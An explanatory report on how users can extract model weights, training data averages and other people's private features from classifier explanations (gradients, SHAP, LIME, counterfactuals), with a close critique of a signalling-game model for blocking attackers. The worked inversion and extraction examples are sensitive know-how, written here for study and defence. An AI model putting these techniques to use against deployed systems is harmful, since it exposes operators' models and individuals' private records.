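# How users can game a machine learning system by repeatedly asking for predictions and explanations

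## What repeated predictions and explanations give to a user

A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "reject", using a rule that its developers fit to past examples. Many organisations that run classifiers attach an explanation to each prediction, in a few numbers or a sentence, of why the input got that result. A rejected applicant can check the explanation for mistakes, contest the decision or plan a better application. European lawyers have long argued over whether data protection law entitles applicants to an explanation. But explanations also give the user information about the model, and a user who keeps asking may learn more than the organisation meant to reveal.

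In this report, the *system* means the model, its explanation method and the organisation that runs them, and a *user* is anyone who sends it inputs. In each *query*, the user submits an input and gets back a prediction and, if the system offers one, an explanation. *Gaming* means using those answers for a purpose the organisation does not intend.

A classifier receives each input as a list of numbers, called features. If each feature is an axis, every possible input is a point, and the *decision boundary* is the line or surface between the points the classifier approves and those it rejects. Suppose a lender rates applicants on two features, x1 for how little they owe and x2 for their income, and approves them if 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 ≥ 5. The boundary is then the straight line 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 = 5. An applicant at (4, 5) scores 2.4 + 2.0 = 4.4, which is 0.6 too low for approval.

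The applicant sees none of this arithmetic. They learn from a bare "rejected" that one point, (4, 5), is on the wrong side of the boundary. If they assume that lower debts and higher income never hurt an application, they can also infer that the lender rejects every point that is no better on either feature. They still don't know how far away the boundary is or which feature they could change to reach it faster.

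### What each explanation adds

Most common explanations are *attributions*, which give each feature a number for its influence on the prediction. The simplest is the *input gradient*, the rate at which the score F changes when one feature moves a little:

∂F/∂xᵢ

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient for image classifiers. They interpreted a large value as marking a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most, which is also useful to someone trying to move the score. In a linear rule the gradient is the weights, so the applicant receives (0.6, 0.4) and learns that one point on the debt rating changes the score as much as one and a half points on income. The applicant still doesn't learn the distance to the boundary.

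Gradients mislead where a score levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from there to x:

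IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The results add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they divide the score among the features. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the applicant receives 2.4 for debt and 2.0 for income. Dividing each number by the applicant's rating for that feature recovers the weights.

Both of those methods require gradients from inside the model. *LIME* needs only the ability to run it. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the method generates many variations on the input, runs the model f on each, weights the results by their closeness πₓ to the original, and fits a simple formula g to them. The explanation is the g that minimises

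L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches f near x and Ω penalises complexity. The lender's score is already linear, so a fit to that score on the two raw features returns 0.6 and 0.4. On a curved boundary the fit holds only nearby, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. One practical detail matters for gaming: they used 5,000 samples to explain a single prediction of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. A user who sends one query to such a system gets a digest of thousands of predictions, and a limit on requests does not count those.

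*SHAP*, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the features to the prediction one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the expected prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. For a linear model with independent features, this simplifies to φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ). If the lender's average applicant has feature values (5, 6) and scores 5.4, the rejected applicant gets φ₁ = −0.6 and φ₂ = −0.4, which add up to the one-point gap between the rejected applicant's score and the average.

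A *counterfactual explanation* has a different form. It names a nearby input that would have received a different prediction. In the example that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use to introduce the idea, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They find the counterfactual x′ by solving

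min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pushes the prediction towards the desired outcome y′, and the second keeps x′ close to x under a distance measure d. If d is straight-line distance, the nearest point the lender accepts is about (4.69, 5.46). The shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, so the applicant moves by 0.6/(0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.15 times the weights.

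The choice of distance d changes the advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest summing the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, because this tends to leave most features unchanged. If the two ratings vary equally, the advice under this distance is to move to (5, 5), with less debt and the same income. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) distinguishes two questions a rejected applicant has: why the lender refused, and how to get the loan in future. Attributions mostly help answer the first, while counterfactuals partly answer the second by providing *recourse*, which is advice to a rejected person on what to change.

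### What a second and a third query add

The applicant may now ask about points other than their own. The table compares four kinds of answer for one applicant, starting each time from the rejection at (4, 5).

| The system returns | Second query | Third query | What the applicant then knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | (6, 5): approved | (5, 5): approved | With income at 5, the boundary lies above 4 and no higher than 5 on debt |
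| Decision and gradient | (6, 5): approved | (5, 5): approved | Both weights; the threshold lies above 4.4 and no higher than 5.0 |
| Decision and SHAP | (5, 6): approved; 0 and 0 | (5, 5): approved; 0 and −0.4 | Both weights, the average applicant, and the same range for the threshold |
| Decision and counterfactual (absolute changes) | (4, 6): rejected; go to (4.33, 6) | None needed | Two points on the boundary, hence the whole line |

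The applicant could also find the boundary from decisions alone, but it would take more queries. Two crossing points determine a straight line, and the applicant can locate each by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. If each interval starts two points wide, eight halvings narrow it to less than 0.01, so the two crossings take sixteen queries. With counterfactuals, the applicant needed only two. One is enough if the system uses straight-line distance and the applicant knows that the rule is linear, because the step from (4, 5) to (4.69, 5.46) is then perpendicular to the boundary and gives its slope. Attacks that copy a model from its explanations build on this kind of calculation.

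The SHAP row, unlike the others, lets a user work out the average ratings of the lender's past customers. Between the first and second queries, both ratings rose by one and their attributions rose by 0.6 and 0.4, so those are the weights. The user can then calculate the averages from the weights and attributions, and so learn about the data while appearing to ask about the rule.

A two-feature linear rule makes the user's task look easier than it usually is. Real models have many features and often curved boundaries, so each answer holds only near the queried point. The comparison between the first row and the rest still applies. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) insist on this comparison in *SoK*, a systematic review of privacy attacks through explanations. They argue that an attack that uses explanations should be compared with the same attacker, with the same background knowledge and number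 of queries, but without the explanations. Many of the studies they reviewed also changed the query strategy or some other part of the attack, so their gains cannot all be attributed to explanations.

### Two aims of gaming

Some users want to extract secret information from the system. Oksuz and colleagues sort 25 studies of such attacks by the attacker's goal. Thirteen concern *model extraction*, building a copy of the model from its answers. Nine concern *membership inference*, working out whether a given record was in the training data. Four concern *model inversion*, reconstructing all or part of a private record (one study falls under two headings).

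In the lender example, a user who has derived the weights and averages can invert a stranger's SHAP report. If the attributions are +0.3 for debt and −0.8 for income, running the linear formula backwards gives 5 + 0.3/0.6 = 5.5 for debt and 6 − 0.8/0.4 = 4 for income, the stranger's exact ratings. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Toma and Kikuchi that recovers features exactly for linear regression when the Shapley values are exact, and one by Luo and colleagues that estimates private features from explanations on Google, Microsoft and IBM services. In these cases the attacker needs somebody else's report, through a leak or careless sharing, so guarding the query interface is only part of a defence.

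Other users want a favourable decision and have no interest in the model itself. They need only one set of inputs that produces that decision and that they can achieve, or appear to achieve. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 57 studies, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) note that counterfactuals are effective for understanding a model but can also help adversaries find the change that flips its output. Wachter and colleagues had already listed fear of such gaming among the reasons organisations do not disclose their algorithms.

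Copying a complicated model can take thousands of queries about invented inputs, while an applicant seeking approval may ask twice about their own case and then alter their record. A cap on queries therefore hinders copying far more. The two aims can also be combined, because a user with a good copy can search it for the easiest way to get approved without sending the lender anything. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a separate problem, in which a provider deceives users by falsifying its explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

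### Gaming and real improvement

An applicant who moves from (4, 5) to (5, 5) gets the loan. The applicant can do this either by repaying some debt or by shifting it into a relative's name, where the lender does not look. The classifier receives (5, 5) in both cases, but only repaying the debt makes the applicant more likely to repay the loan.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming by their causal effects. *Improvement* is a response to the classifier that causes a positive change in the true outcome, here repayment. *Gaming* changes the prediction but not the outcome. The paper's running example is an employer who screens software engineers by their open-source contributions. Contributing more is improvement if it builds skill, but gaming if skilled people merely happen to contribute more. The employer's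 records may look much the same in either case.

Miller and colleagues show that a classifier that relies only on non-causal features can still lead users to improve, provided that working on the underlying cause is easier than faking the symptom. Whether a system prevents gaming therefore depends on more than whether its features cause the outcome. They also prove that designing classifiers to encourage improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure, so a lender cannot avoid that problem by choosing a cleverer scoring rule.

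Counterfactual explanations in their original form don't distinguish between changes that bring real improvement and changes that only alter the prediction. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided causal models, which they thought were hard to build and even harder to explain to lay people. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) point out in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that some recommendations therefore lead to acceptance without any improvement, which means the system itself is recommending that users fool the predictor. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe the consequences for lending in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*. Applicants open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores, the scores predict repayment less well, the lender retrains the model, and the advice that earlier applicants received stops working.

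Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, make the more optimistic assumption that the relation between features and outcomes in the original data still holds after people change their features. An applicant who reaches (5, 5) then has the same chance of repaying as the people who were at (5, 5) all along. This removes the need for a causal map, but it is a strong assumption about the features. Someone who hid a debt would be assigned the same chance of repaying as people who had none. Shrivastava and colleagues consider the assumption best justified where features represent substantive credentials and investments in skill rather than mere signals. For the lender, whether the assumption is reasonable depends largely on whether it can verify what applicants owe.

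The word "gaming" also implies a moral judgement, usually the operator's. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Burrell and others, who argue that people may have a legitimate claim to some control over the rules used to judge them, whether or not they use that control to improve.

### The game theory

Users react to the system's answers, and the system can plan for their reactions, so researchers often model the two as players in a game. A player's *best response* is the action with the highest payoff given what the other player does. Suppose approval is worth 2 to the applicant and each point on either rating costs 1. Raising the debt rating by one point secures the loan for a net gain of 1, while raising the income rating by one and a half points secures it for a net gain of 0.5. Doing nothing gains 0, so the best response is to raise the debt rating. Shrivastava and colleagues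 show that when the rule and the costs are linear, a user who changes anything changes only the feature that adds the most score per unit of cost, and stops at the decision boundary.

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), a player named Jury publishes a classifier, and a player named Contestant sees it and responds. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits first and has the advantage of being able to anticipate the response. As the leader, the lender can work out that 2 units of spending buy at most 1.2 points of score. If it raises the threshold from 5 to 6.2, only applicants who started at 5 or above will find it worth spending to reach the new threshold. But applicants who started between 5 and 6.2 must now spend to obtain a loan that they used to get without spending, and if the spending would have been real improvement, the lender is turning away people who might have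 become good borrowers. For a single feature, Shrivastava and colleagues prove that when responses can improve outcomes, the best threshold lies somewhere between the original and the fully defensive one.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Finding one is harder when a player does not know whom it faces. A player's *type* is a private fact about it, such as whether a user is honest or malicious. A *belief* is the probability that the other player assigns to each type and revises as it observes more behaviour. In a *signalling game*, the informed player moves first and the other must infer its type from that move. *A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models* (2022) applies this framework to explanations. Honest users send ordinary queries, and a malicious user can imitate them while gathering explanations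 until an attack is worth the risk. As long as the imitation is perfect, which game theorists call *pooling*, the queries carry no information about who is sending them, so the system's belief does not change.

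## A signalling game between a system and a user who may be malicious

A malicious user imitating honest ones has to decide when to attack, and the system has to decide when to block. Kavita Kumari, Murtuza Jadliwala, Sumit Kumar Jha and Anindya Maiti modelled these decisions in *A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models*. Each side watches the value of the explanations and the system's trust in the user, and acts once the value crosses a cutoff. The formula for blocking a known attacker is sound, and its derivation is a good introduction to how such games work. The treatment of trust has serious errors, which are easiest to see by comparing the game with the economic models it resembles.

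### The players and their payoffs

Before play begins, the user is randomly assigned to be honest or malicious, and only the user learns which. The system starts with a belief π₀ that the user is honest, and *trust* is the current value of that belief, π. An honest user makes no decisions and only sends ordinary queries. At every moment, a malicious user chooses whether to keep imitating an honest user or to deviate by sending queries that serve an attack. The system chooses whether to keep answering or to block the user. Both deviating and blocking are final. While it answers, the system adds random noise to its explanations, with less noise when trust is higher. The noise provides no formal privacy guarantee.

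A single number, EX, measures how much an explanation is worth. It follows *geometric Brownian motion*, a random process that economists often use for share prices:

dEX = μ·EX dt + σ·EX dW

Over a short time dt, EX grows at an average rate μ, the drift, while random shocks dW, scaled by the volatility σ, move it up or down. The drift and the shocks are both proportional to EX, so they act as percentage changes and EX stays positive. The pair (EX, π) is the state of the game. Both players discount future payoffs at a rate r, which is larger than μ so that an endless stream of payoffs has a finite value today.

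| | User sends ordinary queries | Malicious user attacks | System blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user receives | P·EX | (M + d′)·EX − d if the attack succeeds, M·EX − d if it fails | −k |
| System receives from a malicious user | r_e·EX | −d′ if the attack succeeds | k·EX |
| Honest user receives | P·EX | no attack | P·EX |
| System receives from an honest user | r_e·EX | no attack | r_e·EX |

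Explanations are worth P to any user, and the system gains r_e by providing them. An attack lowers the malicious user's payoff by d, yields information worth M, and brings a further profit d′ if it succeeds. The system receives a reward k for catching an attacker, and k is larger than r_e.

The last two rows of the table are strange. A blocked honest user goes on receiving P·EX, and the system goes on earning r_e·EX, so a false alarm does no harm to either of them. For most businesses, losing honest customers is the main reason to hesitate before blocking anyone. Kumari (2022), in *When and How to Protect?*, a doctoral dissertation, includes another signalling game that does have this cost. In that game, a phone's operating system decides whether to let apps read its motion and light sensors. Suppose it loses A by blocking an honest app, gains B by blocking a malicious one, and loses C by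 letting a malicious one through. If it thinks an app is malicious with probability q, blocking pays when

q(B + C) > (1 − q)A

The more harm a false alarm does, the more probable malice must be before the operating system blocks. In that game, honest apps may also send suspicious-looking requests, which honest users in the explanation game never do.

### When to block a known attacker

Suppose first that the system knows the user is malicious. Blocking the user has a fixed cost c_d, the cost of detection, and a reward that grows with EX. When EX is low, the reward is smaller than c_d. Even once the reward exceeds c_d, the system has a reason to wait a little, because blocking is final and EX may fall again.

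Let V be the value to the system of continuing to answer. It satisfies

rV = μ·EX·V′ + ½σ²·EX²·V″ + r_e·EX

The left side is the return that an asset worth V should earn. The right side is the expected change in V plus the payoff the system is receiving now. The general solution is

V = B₁·EX^β₁ + B₂·EX^β₂ + r_e·EX/(r − μ)

The last term is the value of answering the user's queries forever, and the other two are the value of being able to block later. The exponents β₁ and β₂ solve ½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0, with β₁ greater than 1 and β₂ negative. B₂ = 0 because the term with the negative exponent would otherwise make V infinite as EX approaches zero, where the right to block should be worth nothing.

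Two conditions then determine B₁ and the blocking threshold, u_th, written u for short in the next two equations. *Value matching* requires that continuing and blocking are worth the same at the threshold:

B₁·u^β₁ + r_e·u/(r − μ) = k·u/(r − μ) − c_d

*Smooth pasting* requires that the two values also have the same slope there:

β₁·B₁·u^(β₁ − 1) + r_e/(r − μ) = k/(r − μ)

If the two curves met at a kink, the system could do better by waiting a moment at the threshold, seeing which way EX moved, and blocking only if it had risen. Multiplying the second equation by u/β₁ gives B₁·u^β₁ = (k − r_e)u/(β₁(r − μ)). Substituting this into the first equation and solving for u gives

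u_th = β₁·c_d(r − μ) / ((β₁ − 1)(k − r_e))

With illustrative values of r = 0.1, μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.2, the equation for the exponents reduces to 0.02β² = 0.1, so β₁ = √5, or about 2.24. For one of the attribution methods in their simulation, Kumari and colleagues (2022) set c_d = 1.001, k = 5.4 and r_e = 5. The system then waits until EX reaches a threshold of about 0.36, which is about 1.8 times the EX of 0.20 at which blocking breaks even.

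| One change from these values | u_th |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Detection cost c_d doubles | 0.72 |
| Reward k rises from 5.4 to 5.8 | 0.18 |
| Volatility σ rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Discount rate r rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.66 |
| Drift μ rises from 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.33 |

Higher volatility raises the threshold because waiting is more useful when EX could move far in either direction. A larger reward for catching the attacker lowers the threshold. The damage from a successful attack, d′, does not appear in the formula because the derivation assumes the system always blocks in time. A hospital and a film recommendation site would therefore block at the same point unless the modeller gave the hospital a larger k.

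### Two cutoffs that depend on trust

When the system doesn't know what kind of user it faces, each player's cutoff depends on trust, π. The system blocks the user as soon as EX reaches U(π). A malicious user imitates an honest one while EX is below L(π), and attacks with some probability once EX reaches L(π). Kumari and colleagues (2022) assume that L is never above U. They look for a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which both players' strategies depend only on the current state and trust follows from Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

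They repeat the threshold calculation for the user and get

l_th > β₁·d(r − μ) / ((β₁ − 1)(M + d′ − P))

As expected, the user waits longer to attack when the attack has a higher cost or a lower reward. But the paper writes the value matching and smooth pasting conditions, which are equalities, as inequalities for a successful attack, so the result is at best a lower bound on the user's threshold.

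The formula for the whole curve L(π) has a worse problem:

L(π) = λ(L(π), π)·(r − μ)/P

Here λ is the payoff from ending the game with an attack. In the simulation, Kumari and colleagues set λ equal to L·(0.8e^(aπ) + π)/b, where a and b are constants. L then appears as a factor on both sides of the equation and cancels, leaving a condition on trust alone. Because a is positive in all four settings, at most one level of trust can satisfy this condition. Any L solves the equation at that level, and only L = 0 solves it at other levels. The equation therefore can't produce a cutoff that rises smoothly with trust.

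The uniqueness theorem is also weaker than it sounds. Kumari and colleagues bound L from above using the most informative, least noisy explanation the user might receive, and from below using the least informative one. They identify the equilibrium with the point where the two bounds meet, and prove that there is only one such point if a further inequality holds. But they define an equilibrium of this game as two whole curves, so showing that the bounds meet at only one point doesn't establish a unique equilibrium.

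### The economic original

The game closely resembles earlier models of *limit pricing*, in which an established firm keeps its prices low to convince a potential competitor that entering the market would be unprofitable. In *A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing* (2014), the established firm must send this signal repeatedly, which helps to explain why airlines cut fares on routes that Southwest might enter. *Strategic Pricing in Volatile Markets* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2023) added market demand that follows geometric Brownian motion. The 2022 explanation paper does not cite Gryglewicz or Kolb, but a follow-up, *Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2024), cites a 2019 version of their pricing paper among similar models in economics.

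In the pricing game, the established firm is either strong, with low costs, or weak, with high costs, and only the firm knows which. A weak firm can charge the low prices of a strong one, at some loss of profit, or raise its prices and reveal itself. The competitor can enter at any time for a fixed cost K. It then earns a profit proportional to demand if the established firm is weak and nothing if the firm is strong. Against a firm that it knows to be weak, the competitor enters when demand reaches

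β₁·K(r − μ) / ((β₁ − 1)D)

where D is its rate of profit. This is the formula for u_th, with the entry cost in place of the detection cost and D in place of k − r_e.

If the competitor is unsure, it enters at an upper cutoff U that rises with the firm's reputation for strength. The weak firm starts to reveal that it is weak at a lower cutoff L that falls with its reputation. When demand is low, entry is unlikely to happen soon, so the weak firm gains little by keeping its prices down.

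At L the weak firm must choose at random between keeping its prices low and raising them, which reveals that it is weak. If everyone expected it to raise them for certain, it would prefer to keep them low a moment longer and pass as strong. If everyone expected it never to raise them at L, keeping them low would gain it no reputation, so it would prefer to raise them. In equilibrium it raises them with just enough probability that keeping them low earns a reputation worth the cost.

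Gryglewicz and Kolb prove that exactly one equilibrium of this form exists. They do this by bounding the competitor's cutoff between two extreme cases. The lower bound would be the best cutoff if a weak firm never revealed itself, and the upper bound would be the best if it always revealed itself at a known level of demand. The two bounds converge fast enough that only one solution of the equations stays between them. Gryglewicz and Kolb also show that any Markov equilibrium of the game has two cutoffs, with L below U, though in general these need not be smooth or move steadily in one direction.

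That theorem does not carry over to the explanation game. In the pricing game, the competitor acts when demand is high and the weak firm acts when it is low, so demand moves back and forth between the two cutoffs. In the explanation game, both players act when EX is high, so they race to act first. Gryglewicz and Kolb discuss a reversed version of their model, in which a firm tries to drive out an existing rival and reveals itself when demand is high. Even in that version, the rival leaves when demand is low, and Gryglewicz and Kolb only conjecture that an equilibrium exists.

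### How trust should change

Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, study trust in a simpler setting, without a second strategic player. In each period an agent decides whether to continue with some costly good behaviour or to give up. A strong agent always continues. A weak one continues only when its reputation and the current stakes make it worthwhile. An audience watches and updates its belief π₀ that the agent is strong. When the agent continues, Bayes' rule gives

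π = π₀ / (π₀ + (1 − π₀)(1 − R))

where R is the probability that a weak agent would have given up at that point. If R is 0, both types would have continued, the audience learns nothing, and π equals π₀. If R is 1, only a strong agent would still be there, and π rises to 1.

In one plotted example, the agent earns 5x + π − 5.8 in each period that it continues, where x is the stakes, drawn at random with an average of 1. Suppose its reputation is 0.42. As long as the stakes stay above 0.5, a weak agent continues too, so the reputation stays at 0.42 however many periods pass. If the stakes drop to 0.3, a weak agent quits with a probability of about 0.8, and the reputation of an agent that continues jumps to 0.78. If the stakes then return to 0.4, continuing does not raise its reputation further, because the agent has already resisted a stronger temptation to quit. In equilibrium, the agent's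 reputation depends only on its starting value and the lowest stakes so far.

So a system that answers queries should not trust a user more after a thousand ordinary queries if a malicious user would have sent the same ones. It should trust the user more only when the user passes up an opportunity that a malicious user might have taken.

Kumari and colleagues (2022) print a different rule for a user who has not yet deviated:

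π = 1 / (1 + (1 − π₀)R)

They calculate R from the Brownian motion and describe R as the probability of how close the explanation has come to its maximum value. The table compares the two rules.

| Starting belief π₀ | R | Bayes' rule for an honest type that never deviates | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
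| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

When R is 0, the printed rule gives complete trust for any starting belief above zero. The lowest value the rule can produce is 1/(2 − π₀), which is never below the starting belief and always above one half. A system that starts out 99% sure that a user is malicious would therefore conclude, after any number of ordinary queries, that the user is probably honest.

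The printed rule also isn't Bayes' rule if R is instead the chance that a malicious user is still sending ordinary queries, because it leaves out the starting belief that the user is honest. In the follow-up, Kumari and colleagues describe the rule in words as the probability that an honest user sends queries, set to 1, divided by the total probability that honest and malicious users send them. With this meaning of R, the correct formula is π₀/(π₀ + (1 − π₀)R). It does give 1 when R is 0, but when R is 1 it gives π₀, while the printed rule gives 1/(2 − π₀).

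The rule also conflicts with the rest of the game. In the model, EX follows the same process for honest users and for malicious users who imitate them, so the system can't use its level to distinguish between them. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge this when they derive the players' values, keeping trust constant while the malicious user imitates honest users, but their rule changes trust as EX moves. Since the system adds less noise for users it trusts more, the error gives suspected users clearer explanations than they should get.

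The 2024 follow-up, which applies the game to membership inference, gives the same rule. Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues (2025) published a version as a Springer book chapter with the same title. This criticism concerns the rule in the 2022 and 2024 papers.

### Why more trust leads to earlier blocking

Kumari and colleagues (2022) describe U inconsistently. When they set up their game, they call it an increasing function of trust. This is what one would expect from the pricing game, in which the competitor waits longer the more it believes the established firm is strong. But they later give conditions under which U never increases with trust, and in their plots it falls as trust approaches 1. The system would then block a user it trusts at a lower EX than one it suspects.

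Their explanation is that a user whose EX is near the maximum is less likely to be honest when π is large. But π is the probability that the user is honest, so a larger π means the user is more likely to be honest. They may mean that malicious users who imitate honest ones well earn trust, so the system should be most careful with the users it trusts most. A correctly calculated belief already accounts for imitation, though, so the system has no reason to correct for it again.

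The actual cause is in the algebra. To find U, Kumari and colleagues add a third condition, that the system's value at L is exactly r_e·L/(r − μ), the value of answering forever. This treats the right to block as worthless whenever EX is at L. If L is far below U, the condition hardly matters and U equals u_th, or 0.36 with the numbers above. As L approaches U, the system has to use its right before it loses it, and U falls towards the break-even value of 0.20. L rises with trust, so U falls. (The printed formula for U also omits c_d, which makes little difference in the simulation because every setting has c_d close to 1.)

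None of this takes into account how likely the user is to be malicious. The payoff from blocking is k·U/(r − μ) − c_d at every level of trust, as if the system were certain that it had caught an attacker. Gryglewicz and Kolb instead multiply the competitor's profit by the probability that the established firm is weak. Doing the same here, with trust held constant, changes the blocking threshold to

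u_th / (1 − π)

The threshold now rises with trust. It is 0.72 when the system rates the user as likely to be honest as not, and 3.6 when trust is 0.9. In the pricing game the competitor waits even longer, because it may learn more about the firm in the meantime.

Counting false alarms against the system makes a larger difference. If the system gains nothing from an honest user it blocks, then even at a very high EX, blocking can be the better choice only when (1 − π)k is greater than r_e. With k = 5.4 and r_e = 5, trust must be below about 7%. The paper's other three settings for k give limits of 7%, 20% and 50%. The printed belief rule keeps trust above 50% until the user deviates, so a system that used this rule and counted its false alarms would never block a user who was still imitating an honest one.

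### The simulation

Kumari and colleagues (2022) tested the game with MobileNet, an image classifier, and 500 random images of flowers. They explained each classification with four attribution methods: the gradient (which they call Saliency Maps), Integrated Gradients, Gradient*Input and ε-LRP. Gradient*Input multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature. ε-LRP works backwards from the classifier's output, dividing the score at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it.

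Kumari and colleagues averaged each explanation into one number, then used the mean and standard deviation of those numbers to generate a series of future explanations by geometric Brownian motion. After this step, they neither use nor attack MobileNet. The user "compromises the system" if the simulated value reaches the user's threshold before the system blocks them.

An average is a poor measure of what an attacker learns. Attributions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have the same average but imply different ways of getting a loan. In the lender example, the SHAP reply to the second query was 0 for both features, so its value by this measure is zero, yet the user learned both weights and the averages of past applicants by combining it with the first reply. EX can also fall after a less revealing answer, which leaves the attacker worse off in the game, even though a user who has learned a weight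 still knows it. A user who asks the same question twice receives P·EX for both answers, although the second should add nothing.

The choice of Brownian motion is just as hard to defend. Gryglewicz and Kolb use it to model demand because demand stays positive, has a long-term trend, and suffers shocks in both directions. They expect similar results if demand tended to return to an average level. The main problem is that a user chooses which queries to send, whereas neither firm in their model controls demand. In the follow-up, Kumari and colleagues argue that Brownian motion suits decisions based on continuously changing information and can take account of history. However, the future of a geometric Brownian motion depends only on its current value, so any effect of history must come from elsewhere in the model. They also assume that an attacker's best queries would produce such a path, and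 leave aside how the attacker would choose them.

The flower images don't supply the missing evidence for the assumption that EX follows Brownian motion. Values for random images scatter around an average, so a high value for one image is no reason to expect a high value for the next, whereas in Brownian motion each value builds on the one before. The drift and volatility describe changes from one query to the next, which can't be worked out from the mean and standard deviation of 500 separate values. The assumption also matters for honest users. With the illustrative drift and volatility used earlier, EX is certain to reach any fixed cutoff eventually, so an honest user who kept asking would lose access.

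The payoffs differed from one attribution method to another, and Kumari and colleagues set them by hand.

| Attribution method | Reward for blocking, k | Cost of attacking, d | Profit from attack, d′ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency Maps | 6.227 | 13 | 20 | System blocks the user |
| ε-LRP | 5.38 | 19.5 | 7.615 | System blocks the user |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.4 | 35 | 20 | System blocks the user |
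| Gradient*Input | 10 | 4.62 | 30 | User succeeds |

The results do not show that Gradient*Input is the most dangerous method to offer, because its setting also gave the user the smallest deduction for attacking and the largest profit, and gave the system the largest reward for blocking. Kumari and colleagues also report only one outcome for each method. The process is random, so another draw might have produced a different winner.

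In the simulation, the system stopped the user under Saliency Maps but lost to the user under Gradient*Input, even though the two methods give an attacker practically the same information. A user knows their own input, so they can divide each Gradient*Input value by the feature's value and recover the gradient, except where the feature is zero. The 2024 follow-up notes that releasing Gradient*Input is equivalent to releasing Saliency Maps. The different outcomes must therefore come from the hand-set payoffs, the scale of the numbers or the random draw.

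## Finding out who was in the training data

In the 2022 game, the malicious user gathers explanations for an unspecified attack. In the 2024 follow-up, the attacker already has a person's record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data, which is called membership inference. That information can be private. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

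### Why attributions vary less for training members

Models usually make smaller errors on the records they learned from than on new ones. An attacker could use this directly, but only with the correct answer for each record and the formula that measures the model's error, called the loss. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that an attribution can serve as a substitute. They measure how much the numbers φ₁, φ₂, … in one attribution differ from their average φ̄:

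Var(φ) = Σᵢ (φᵢ − φ̄)²

The attacker submits a record x, computes the variance of the attribution that comes back, and calls x a member if

Var(φ(x)) ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold the attacker has chosen.

Suppose the lender's model converts its score into a probability of repayment, p, using an S-shaped logistic curve, with p = 50% at the decision boundary. The gradient of p is then p(1 − p) × (0.6, 0.4). For an applicant on the boundary, this is (0.15, 0.10), with a variance of 0.00125. For an applicant whose score is three points above the boundary, p is about 95%, the gradient is about (0.027, 0.018), and the variance is about 0.00004, roughly a thirtieth as large. Debt still matters one and a half times as much as income, but both numbers are smaller because the curve is nearly flat that far from the boundary. The variance mostly measures the attribution's overall size, and Shokri and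 colleagues got the same results when they added up the absolute values instead.

Training tends to push the boundary away from the training records, because that reduces the loss on them. New records therefore lie closer to the boundary on average, and their attributions vary more. But a typical applicant whom the model has never seen may also be far from the boundary, and the rule would wrongly classify that applicant as a member. It would also miss a member who is still close to the boundary after training.

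The lender's two-feature rule would leak very little this way, because a straight line cannot bend away from each applicant separately. Shokri and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data, where membership had almost no correlation with the size of the gradient when there were up to about 100 features. A correlation appeared when there were between 1,000 and 10,000 features, then weakened as the model began to fail even on its training records.

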